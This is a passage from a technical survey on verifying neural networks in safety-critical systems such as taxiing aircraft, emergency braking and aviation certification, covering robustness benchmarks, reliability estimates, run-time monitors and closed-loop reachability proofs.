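A norm ball limits the change to each pixel, but harmless real changes often exceed that limit. If a camera moves so that the image shifts by one pixel, a pixel at a sharp edge can go from black to white, an L-infinity distance of 1. The ball also contains many images that an ordinary lens or sensor would hardly ever produce, such as most of those in which each pixel is independently 0.1 lighter or darker.

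The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2025 competition uses camera motion instead. A network has to recognise indoor objects from 20 classes while the camera moves along one axis or rotates about another. Kaulen and colleagues give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the permitted changes. The first is a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, so it would take 500 such intervals, end to end, to cover one centimetre.

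How the benchmark represents motion probably contributes to these small limits. A single number describes the camera's movement, but the verifier receives a box that gives the range of each of 5,376 pixel values over the whole movement. The box therefore includes images in which one pixel has its value from the start of the movement and its neighbour has its value from the end. No camera position produces such an image, but the network must classify it correctly for the proof to succeed.

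Another benchmark in the competition uses a learned model of shear, a distortion that slants a handwritten digit. A generator slants an original MNIST image according to a short list of numbers and passes the result to a classifier. The verifier keeps the original image fixed and examines a ball in the space of distortions. That ball can include changes that move a whole stroke sideways, which a small ball around the original image could not.

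However, the proof covers only the images that the generator produces, so it excludes any kinds of slant the generator has not learned. If the generator also damages the digit, the network may fail on images that should no longer have the original label. The verifier cannot compare the generator's output with real distortions, so someone has to do this separately.

### Correct answers and harmful errors

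A network can be consistently wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, give the example of a classifier that labels every image "dog", which is perfectly robust but useless. They therefore measure astuteness, or robustness with respect to the true label. Certified accuracy also requires correct labels, but only for test inputs with known labels.

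Even with correct labels, certified accuracy counts all errors equally. Two networks that read traffic lights could each have a certified accuracy of 99%, even if one only mistakes green for red and the other only mistakes red for green, which is far more dangerous. Checking targeted robustness can distinguish these errors if someone has identified which ones are dangerous.

A property can also fail to cover an important error. In an object-detection benchmark from the 2025 competition, the property holds if at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A network can satisfy this property while also reporting an obstacle that isn't there, which might make a car brake sharply.

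In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) derive a network's requirements from the hazards of the whole system. They first use a hazard and operability study, a systematic search for ways a system could depart from its intended behaviour. They then build a fault tree, which traces an accident back to combinations of component failures. Engineers can assign probabilities to these failures to work out how often each component can be allowed to fail.

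For example, suppose a collision happens only if a camera network and a radar both miss an obstacle. The camera network misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles, and the radar misses 1 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both miss 1 in 10 million obstacles. If the camera network also fails whenever the radar does, perhaps because of heavy rain, both miss 1 in 10,000.

A low overall error rate for the network is therefore not enough to calculate the system's risk. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using an overall error rate only when the network's failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, they recommend guarantees about the input the network is processing.

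### From one frame to an hour of operation

An error rate that looks small for one image can be large for a system that runs continuously. A network that processes 10 frames a second processes 36,000 frames in an hour. If its failure probability is 1 in 10,000 per frame, it fails on 3.6 of them on average.

Whether the failures are independent affects the danger but not this average. Suppose the car ignores any misreading that lasts fewer than three frames. If failures were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28 million hours. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever causes one error may cause the next. If the failures came in bursts of 36 frames, with an average of one burst every ten hours, the average would still be 3.6 failures per hour, but the car would misread its surroundings for 3.6 seconds at a time.

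Even if failures in different frames are not independent, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is at most 36,000 times the failure probability per frame. Keeping this bound below 1% requires a failure probability of no more than about 1 in 3.6 million per frame. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need to test about 11 million independent frames without a failure.

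A deterministic proof has no failure probability that accumulates over a sequence of frames. If every frame falls in a region where the network provably gives the correct label, the network labels the whole sequence correctly. But a proof for one frame does not show that the next frame will fall in a verified region.

The network's answers also affect its later inputs. If a network gives the wrong position for an aircraft on a taxiway, the aircraft may steer away from the centre line. The next image then shows the taxiway from an unusual angle, which may make another error more likely. But the controller may also correct a single error before it causes harm. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore express the requirements on a network as permitted sequences of answers instead of judging each answer separately.

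### Reliability estimates weighted by use

Local robustness results can support a broader claim if they are combined with data on how often each kind of input occurs. Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into small cells and estimate the probability that the network misclassifies the next input:

λ = Op_1 λ_1 + Op_2 λ_2 + … + Op_m λ_m.

Op_i is the probability that an input falls in cell i during operation, and λ_i is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The operational profile is the set of probabilities of the different inputs in operation.

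Suppose three cells have error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, and receive 90%, 9% and 1% of inputs respectively. The error rate weighted by input share is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.38%, while the simple average is about 7%. The third cell accounts for more than half of the errors, although it receives only 1% of inputs.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the terms as follows:

1. Find the smallest distance between data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that.
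2. Estimate the operational profile by placing a smooth bump of probability at each data point and adding the bumps together.
3. Give each cell the label of the data points inside it. If a cell is empty, use the label that the network gives most often to random points in it. If a cell contains conflicting labels, set its error rate to 1.
4. In each remaining cell, run the network on random points and count the errors.
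5. Add the weighted error rates and calculate a confidence bound from the uncertainty in each estimate.

The result depends on six assumptions:

1. The estimates of all the cell probabilities and error rates are independent.
2. Inputs with different true labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the available data are sufficient to estimate it.
3. The data are a random sample of the inputs in operation.
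4. All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same true label.
5. In every cell, the network is more accurate than random guessing.
6. Inputs within a cell are equally likely.

Developers often break the third assumption by collecting similar numbers of examples for each class, even though some classes are rare in use. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the profile from separate operational data, which do not need labels.

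The fifth assumption is meant to justify letting the network label the empty cells, but it is too weak when there are more than two classes. With ten classes, random guessing is correct 10% of the time. A network that is correct on 15% of a cell and gives the same wrong label to the other 85% satisfies the assumption, but the vote produces the wrong label. The method then records an error rate of 15% instead of 85%.

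Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three sets of points in a square and on two image datasets. One set of points comes from a challenge by the company Siemens Mobility.

| Data | Test error | Simple average over cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
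| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

If the test points also represent operation, their error rate estimates the same quantity as the weighted figure. On the sparse points, however, the test error is nearly ten times the weighted figure. Zhao and colleagues interpret low error rates within cells as evidence that the networks are robust. The labelling of empty cells could also explain the low rates, because a network that is wrong throughout an empty cell receives a perfect score there. The smaller gap for the dense points is consistent with this explanation, although the networks and test sets also differ.

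The reported confidence bounds may also be too low. For the Siemens points, the paper gives an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. With that variance, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.88%. The published bound is correct only if the number listed as the variance is the standard deviation.

Zhao and colleagues used a neural network to compress each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16. They divided these smaller spaces into cells and checked balls around sample images from the most probable cells (170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10). At the reported time per cell, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. The image estimates have no confidence bounds.

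The MNIST estimate is higher than the ordinary test error because it includes errors on altered images as well as on the originals. At ten frames a second, an error rate of 3.65% would mean about 1,300 errors an hour. The method assumes that successive inputs are independent, so it cannot show whether these errors would come in bursts.

Formal proofs can replace sampling in this calculation. If a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout a cell, λ_i is zero. If it proves this for only part of the cell, λ_i is at most the unproved share. Zhao and colleagues suggest setting λ_i to the proved share, which appears to be a mistake because λ_i is an error rate.

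In high dimensions, however, a proof that covers only part of a cell contributes almost nothing to an estimate of the cell's error rate. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that the distance within which the true label stays constant is typically three to seven times the radius used in robustness studies. If a cell is three times as wide as a verified ball along each of 784 dimensions, the ball fills 3^−784, or about 10^−374, of the cell. The worst-case error rate for the rest of the cell is 100%. A useful estimate therefore needs either sampling or a proof that covers nearly the whole cell.

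Bensalem and colleagues connect the weighted error rate to existing safety engineering. They equate it with the probability of failure on demand, a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. They argue that absolute guarantees are infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain, and propose statistical guarantees of the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

In this formula, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, not the radius of a ball, and δ limits the chance that the data have led to a wrong conclusion. They propose obtaining such a guarantee by running the network alongside a monitor that compares the network's behaviour with past cases. One bound would limit the errors among cases that the monitor classifies as familiar, and another would limit how often it wrongly classifies a case as familiar. They leave deriving a combined guarantee to future work.

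### What aviation guidance accepts

Aviation guidance treats formal robustness proofs as supporting evidence. In the 2023 report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace concluded that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use its output on the ground, so an error does not directly affect aircraft control.

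Collins Aerospace also contributed a benchmark on remaining life to the verification competition, with three networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. The robustness checks change 2 to 16 of the inputs by 5% to 40%. Other checks test whether the estimate moves in the expected direction when measurements shift, or stays within an expected range under given conditions. These properties are closer to an engineering requirement than simply requiring a label to stay constant. But EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded that the tools need further development to handle larger problems.

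EASA gives more specific guidance in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Three objectives are particularly relevant:

- *LM-12* asks applicants to verify that the trained model is stable under disturbances such as sensor noise. The evidence must cover the model's whole operational design domain, meaning all the conditions in which it is supposed to work.
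- *LM-13* asks for evidence of robustness in adverse conditions, including snow and fog for vision systems. EASA calls formal methods promising for this purpose but notes that they currently appear to be limited to local evaluations. It also suggests using mixed-integer solvers to find adversarial inputs, which developers can then add to the training data.
- *IMP-06* asks applicants to show that converting the model for use on its final hardware has not harmed its required properties. EASA expects that this will require specific verification methods, such as formal methods.

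Proofs about individual balls could contribute to the evidence for LM-12 but could not satisfy it alone, because they leave most of the operational domain unexamined. IMP-06 matters because a proof about the trained model may not apply to the version in the aircraft. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample can violate a property on one computer but not on another.

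Formal rules and industry standards are still developing. EASA's follow-up research project, MLEAP, studied representative data, performance on new inputs, and robustness. EASA is using the results in its rulemaking. It has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act.

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for aeronautical systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

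## Proofs about a whole system that contains a neural network

Proving that an aircraft stays on its taxiway requires reasoning about a closed loop, a system whose outputs change what it senses next. A camera photographs the taxiway, a network estimates the aircraft's position from the photograph, and a controller steers. The aircraft then moves, which changes the next photograph. Engineers have equations for the steering and the movement, but not for every photograph the camera might take. Any proof about the loop therefore has to assume something about the camera or find a way to avoid such an assumption.

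### Contracts between components

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits a system into parts and proves a contract for each, a statement that the part guarantees some behaviour whenever stated assumptions hold. Suppose the parts are M1 and M2, and P is the property that the whole system should have. The basic rule is:

1. Prove that M1 ensures P whenever the rest of the system satisfies an assumption A.
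2. Prove that M2 satisfies A.
3. Conclude that M1 and M2 together satisfy P.

For example, suppose we prove that a car will stop before a junction if its brakes receive the command at least 40 metres away, and separately that the camera and network always give the command by that point. Together, these prove that the car stops before the junction. Neither proof has to consider both parts at once, which avoids checking up to a million combined states if each part has 1,000.

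In a closed loop, the proof about each part may rely on the other part's guarantee. Păsăreanu and colleagues note in their 2018 white paper that such circular reasoning can be sound if it uses induction, for instance over time. The proof then uses each part's good behaviour up to one moment to show that the other behaves well at the next.

### Verified regions as contracts

The white paper proposes using the verified regions of DeepSafe, which come from clusters of similar inputs, as contracts for a network that reads traffic lights. The property P is that whenever the light ahead is red, the car's speed reaches zero within three seconds. The proof relies on two contracts:

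- *Brakes and vehicle:* whenever the network's label is "red", the speed reaches zero within three seconds.
- *Network:* every image within distance r of a verified region's centre receives the same label as the centre.

Păsăreanu and colleagues present the proof as complete if the two contracts together imply P, but the contracts alone do not imply P. Suppose glare moves the image of a red light outside every verified region, and the network labels it "green". The car then drives through the light, even though both contracts are satisfied. The network's contract covers only images inside the regions, and the brakes satisfy theirs because they never received the label "red".

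The proof also needs the premise that every image of a red light lies in a verified region labelled "red". For images this is far from true, because balls of the usual size around known images contain almost no new images.

The white paper acknowledges that its evidence is conditional and proposes run-time guards. A guard checks whether each new input lies in a verified region and triggers a fail-safe action, such as braking, if it does not. The check takes little computation when the network has few input variables. For ACAS Xu, comparing one input with the centres of all 177 regions that the white paper reports takes fewer than a thousand subtractions.

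With a guard, the image of the red light no longer has to fall in a verified region, but the proof needs two other premises. The fail-safe action must stop the car in time, and no image of a red light may lie in a region verified as "green". The second premise is hard to ensure when the distance between images is measured by comparing their pixels. Two photographs of the same junction, one with a red light and one with a green light, may differ only in the few pixels that show the lamps, so they can be closer together than photographs of red lights at two different junctions.

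A guard also makes the car brake almost constantly in everyday use if the regions cover few of the images that the camera takes.

The contract for the brakes is demanding too, because they must stop the car after a single frame labelled "red", even if the network labels the next frames "green". A more realistic contract might require the label to stay "red" until the car stops. At ten frames a second, about 30 successive images would then have to fall in verified regions.

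In their 2023 paper on assumption generation, Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the white paper left open how its contracts relate to the property of the whole system.

### Deriving the requirement from the system

The 2023 paper reverses the procedure by starting with the controller and the vehicle and calculating the conditions the network's outputs must meet for the system to be safe. The result is the weakest assumption, the one that rules out as little as possible. A network satisfies it exactly when the system containing that network is safe.

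The test case is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a photograph to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or points more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues model the controller and the aircraft as a machine with a finite number of states. In the simplest version, the aircraft is in the left, centre or right band of the taxiway and heads left, straight or right, so there are nine possible estimates of its position and heading. The controller responds to each estimate with a command to go straight, turn left or turn right. If every estimate is correct, the model never reaches a failure.

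The algorithm then allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, and mark every state that violates the property as an error. Hide all signals except those that the assumption may mention.
2. Work backwards from the errors. If the system can move from a state to an error before the network gives another estimate, mark that state as an error too.
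3. Merge the states that the visible signals cannot distinguish. If any state in a merged group is an error, treat the whole group as one.
4. Add a state for sequences of signals that the controller and aircraft never produce, and place no restriction on these.
5. Delete the error state and every transition that leads to it. The remaining machine accepts only safe sequences.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, and the network wrongly estimates that it is heading left. The controller turns right, which puts the aircraft in the right-hand band, heading right. Going straight would now take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed the heading limit. The next estimate must therefore make the controller turn left.

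Three of the nine estimates do this: "right band, heading right", "right band, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". Only the first is correct, but the other two are harmless. The requirement therefore allows some wrong estimates, as long as they aren't dangerous. The industrial partner uses such rules to help define its requirements for the network.

### Using the assumption as a monitor

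Păsăreanu and colleagues say that proving the camera and TaxiNet satisfy the assumption is infeasible, so they propose a monitor that checks it during operation. The monitor follows the sequence of estimates and aborts as soon as one violates the assumption. The aircraft does not know its true position, so the monitor needs a version of the assumption that depends only on the estimates. This version is stricter because it uses less information, and for some systems it may allow nothing.

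The monitors are small. With three position bands, the combined model of controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, confirmed that the monitored system never violates either safety limit. It also showed that the probability of an abort approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The error rates in the paper's appendix imply that the monitor would abort within the first two estimates on about 8% of journeys. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight would need a different fail-safe action.

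This guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft. It requires no assumptions about the camera, the weather or the network, and it uses no local robustness results. In the model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and receives only the command to go straight stays on the line forever. A network that output "centre, heading straight" for every photograph would therefore satisfy the monitor, even if the lens were covered. A real aircraft would gradually drift off the line because of wind or a slight slope.

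### Replacing the camera and network with measured error rates

The monitor guards against the worst possible network. To estimate how often the actual network would cause a failure, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and TaxiNet with a table of probabilities. They ran the network on 11,108 photographs for which the aircraft's true position was known and counted how often it gave each answer. The results for heading are:

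| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers five position bands, each about 3.2 metres wide. Together with the controller and the aircraft's movements, these tables form a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. PRISM can calculate the probability of a failure within a given number of moves. The size of the Markov chain does not depend on the size of the network.

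An aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. To leave on the right, it must wrongly turn right (probability 26.6%), then go straight when it should turn back (19.9%), then make the same mistake again in the outermost band (17.2%). The product of these probabilities is 0.91%. Leaving on the left adds less than 0.01%, mainly because TaxiNet recognises a left heading much more reliably than a right one.

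### A guard for the taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues then add a run-time guard that checks the network for selected patterns of neuron values that accompany large errors. They had found these patterns by training decision trees on a separate set of 5,554 images. If an image produces one of the selected patterns, it fails the check and the system takes another photograph. The system aborts after ten failures in a row.

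The check passes 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. On these images, TaxiNet puts the aircraft in the correct position band 65.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the whole set, and its accuracy for heading rises from 70.0% to 76%. The paper shows the resulting failure probabilities as graphs. Recalculating its published model gives these values:

| Moves | Leaves the taxiway, no guard | Leaves the taxiway, with guard |
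|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 7.1% | 4.1% |

Over three moves, the guard also reduces the probability of exceeding the heading limit from 1.7% to 0.8%. A modest gain in accuracy has a larger effect on safety because a failure requires several errors in a row.

The guard may be less effective in practice. The model treats each new photograph as an independent attempt with an 82.1% chance of passing, so ten failures in a row occur about once in 30 million checks. But if fog or a dirty lens causes one photograph to fail, the next will probably fail too. The model also keeps the aircraft still while the system takes more photographs.

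A local robustness check could serve as the guard if it were fast enough. The system would accept an estimate only if a verifier proved that small changes to the photograph would not affect the estimate. The check would run on each image as it arrived, so it would not need to cover all images in advance. However, a robust estimate can still be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues could not use existing local robustness checks because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of labels and uses a smooth alternative to ReLU, and because they did not have its training data.

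### What the probabilities assume

The calculation is exact for the model, but as Păsăreanu and colleagues state, the model assumes that the test photographs are independent samples from the same distribution as those taken in operation, and that this distribution never changes. The model also treats errors in successive photographs as independent once the aircraft's true position is known, and errors in position as independent of errors in heading. If the same error occurs in bursts, failure could be much more likely than the model predicts.

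The measured rates are also uncertain. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so this error has a probability of zero in the model, although the data are consistent with any rate up to about 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but it could not handle more than three moves within a two-hour limit. Even then, they had to leave out the errors that never occurred in the data.

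### Bright and dark taxiways

An average error rate can hide large differences between conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet photographs into bright and dark images. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They therefore calculated error rates separately for each condition and analysed journeys made up of 20-step stretches. The table gives the highest probability of leaving the taxiway or exceeding the heading limit if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and heading straight.

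| Lighting on two successive stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One average table for both | 30.7% |

The average table overstates the risk in bright conditions by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half.

A designer may not know in advance when the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds for any order of conditions. It requires a condition on the aircraft's likely positions at the start of a stretch, and a number ε, with two properties. If the condition holds, the probability of failure during the stretch is at most ε in any of the lighting conditions. If the aircraft does not fail, the condition holds again at the end. The probability of failure over k stretches is then at most

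1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For bright stretches alone, they proved the bound with ε = 0.01, so the limit for ten stretches is 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, they used ε = 0.306. The limit is then 52% for two stretches and 97% for ten, which is too high to support a safety claim.

They applied the same method to a simulated model of a racing car that senses the track with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. They obtained a failure probability of zero for any number of straight segments. For four left turns, it was 33.8% from a good starting position, and for four right turns it was 6.9%. The result of zero depends on the measured error rates, in which an error that never occurred during testing counts as impossible.

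Separating the conditions replaces one fixed distribution with two, but the guarantee still does not cover dusk, rain or any other condition without its own data. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the high failure probabilities at face value, because the models are highly simplified.

### Calculating every reachable state

If a controller receives the state of the system directly, there is no camera to model, and a verifier can analyse the loop itself. Reachability analysis calculates all the states that the system could be in at each moment:

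1. Start with a set of initial states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the network's outputs over the whole set.
3. Calculate every state that the equations of motion could produce before the controller's next decision.
4. Check the result against the unsafe states, then use it as the new starting set and repeat.

Treating linked values as independent loosens the bounds, as it does inside a network. A car on the left of its lane steers right, but an analysis that keeps only the range of positions and the range of steering commands also includes cars on the left that steer further left. The calculated set of states then grows at every step until it includes unsafe states. To avoid this, the tool CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of CROWN with polynomials that describe the motion.

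In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) to 12 benchmarks. In one, a car follows another that suddenly slows down, and a network adjusts the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. Each tool took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to prove that the cars keep a safe distance for five seconds.

Another benchmark uses a system related to ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. An aircraft about 130 feet above an intruder is descending, and must stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved this for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, the result depends on how the pilot accelerates, which a proof about the networks alone would not cover. The aircraft keeps this separation if the pilot always chooses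 the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always makes the worst choice.

Other benchmarks were harder. Simulations suggest that a controller for docking a spacecraft is safe, but none of the tools could prove it for the full range of starting states. CORA verified a quadrotor drone in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach took almost an hour, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a smaller range of starting states. CORA could verify a controller that balances a pole on a cart only when each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its size.

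Robust training makes closed-loop proofs easier too. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinarily trained controller for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained using whole sets of states.

Details of how a tool models the system can change the result. In the benchmarks, a controller normally keeps each command constant until its next decision, but immrax models the controller as reacting continuously. Under that model, a pendulum controller that the other three tools had verified violates its specification.

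The proofs hold for every starting state in the given range, provided that the equations of motion are correct and the controller's inputs are accurate. They use the same bound propagation as local robustness verifiers, but to bound the controller's command rather than to show that a label stays constant. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, whereas a single TaxiNet photograph consists of 216,000 numbers.

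### Learned models of sensor noise

Researchers can extend reachability analysis to systems that use cameras by training an image generator that turns the system's state into an image. They then analyse the generator together with the perception network and the controller.

If the sensor model is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real system. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey et al., 2023) describes earlier controllers for a small racing car that researchers had verified in a simulated environment. The real car crashed several times because shiny surfaces reflected some LiDAR beams away from the sensor, which made walls look like gaps in its readings. Covering these surfaces greatly reduced the number of crashes.

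Waite and colleagues therefore combine an ideal sensor model with a learned model of the noise in real data. They train an image generator to model gradual effects such as blur. Reflections appear and disappear abruptly, which a continuous network cannot reproduce without also producing every value in between, so they train a classifier to predict which beams will fail and set those beams to the maximum range. After adding another network that removes the noise, they verify that the racing car is safe under the kind of LiDAR noise associated with the crashes.

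They test the noise model by its effect on the controller, not by comparing individual measurements. If the model predicts a failure in the beam next to the one that failed, the measurements differ greatly, but the car may steer the same way.

### Learned images for emergency braking

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verify a car that has to stop before reaching an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, and another uses the estimate and the car's speed to set the brakes, 20 times a second. They divide the initial states, which cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells.

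Earlier work replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network, an image generator whose random inputs have no physical meaning. A proof over a range of these inputs does not correspond to any clear range of conditions. Akinwande and colleagues train a world model that produces an image from the distance and the height of the sun, so a proof over all sun heights from 0 to 90 degrees covers a definite range of conditions. The proof allows the sun's height to differ in every frame, which makes it harder and covers more cases than necessary.

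For each cell, their procedure first simulates thousands of random journeys to look for a collision. If it finds none, it calculates forwards from the cell to find the reachable states, splitting the cell where the bounds are too loose. For the cells that remain, it also works backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to it. If the forward and backward sets do not overlap, the cell is safe.

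| Image generator | Verifier | Proved safe | Collision found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, grey-scale | Cai and colleagues (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Earlier generator, grey-scale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the collisions are unavoidable. At full braking, the model car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs 57 metres to stop from the highest speed. No controller could prevent a collision in about 32% of the state space, and the procedure found collisions in about 35% of the cells. Almost all the cells coloured as unresolved are ones that the procedure had not yet analysed.

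The colour results use a simpler distance network than the original benchmark, which uses an attention network. Current bounding methods handle attention networks poorly. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The larger attention network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the simpler one.

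If a cell is proved, the car stops in time for every distance and speed in the cell and every image the generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally connects these images to a real camera. They trained and tested the world model on images from a driving simulator. The model's only source of variation is the height of the sun, so it includes no rain or dirt on the lens. They also do not claim that the proofs hold despite rounding errors in the software that calculates the bounds.

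### Could local robustness close the gap to a real camera?

Local robustness could in principle extend the proof from generated images to real ones. If every real image lay within ε of a generated image for the same state and conditions, a proof that also covered the ε-ball around each generated image would apply to the real camera. The distance estimate could vary slightly within each ball, since the brakes can tolerate small errors.

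Current image generators are not accurate enough for this. On held-out images, the colour world model has a root-mean-square error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 of the 255 brightness steps. The largest error in an image is at least as big as its root-mean-square error, so the balls would need a radius of 30/255 or more. Even at 8/255, the best certified accuracy for CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size, is only about 40%. The best world model for a taxiing benchmark with simpler scenes has an error of 0.032, or about eight brightness steps.
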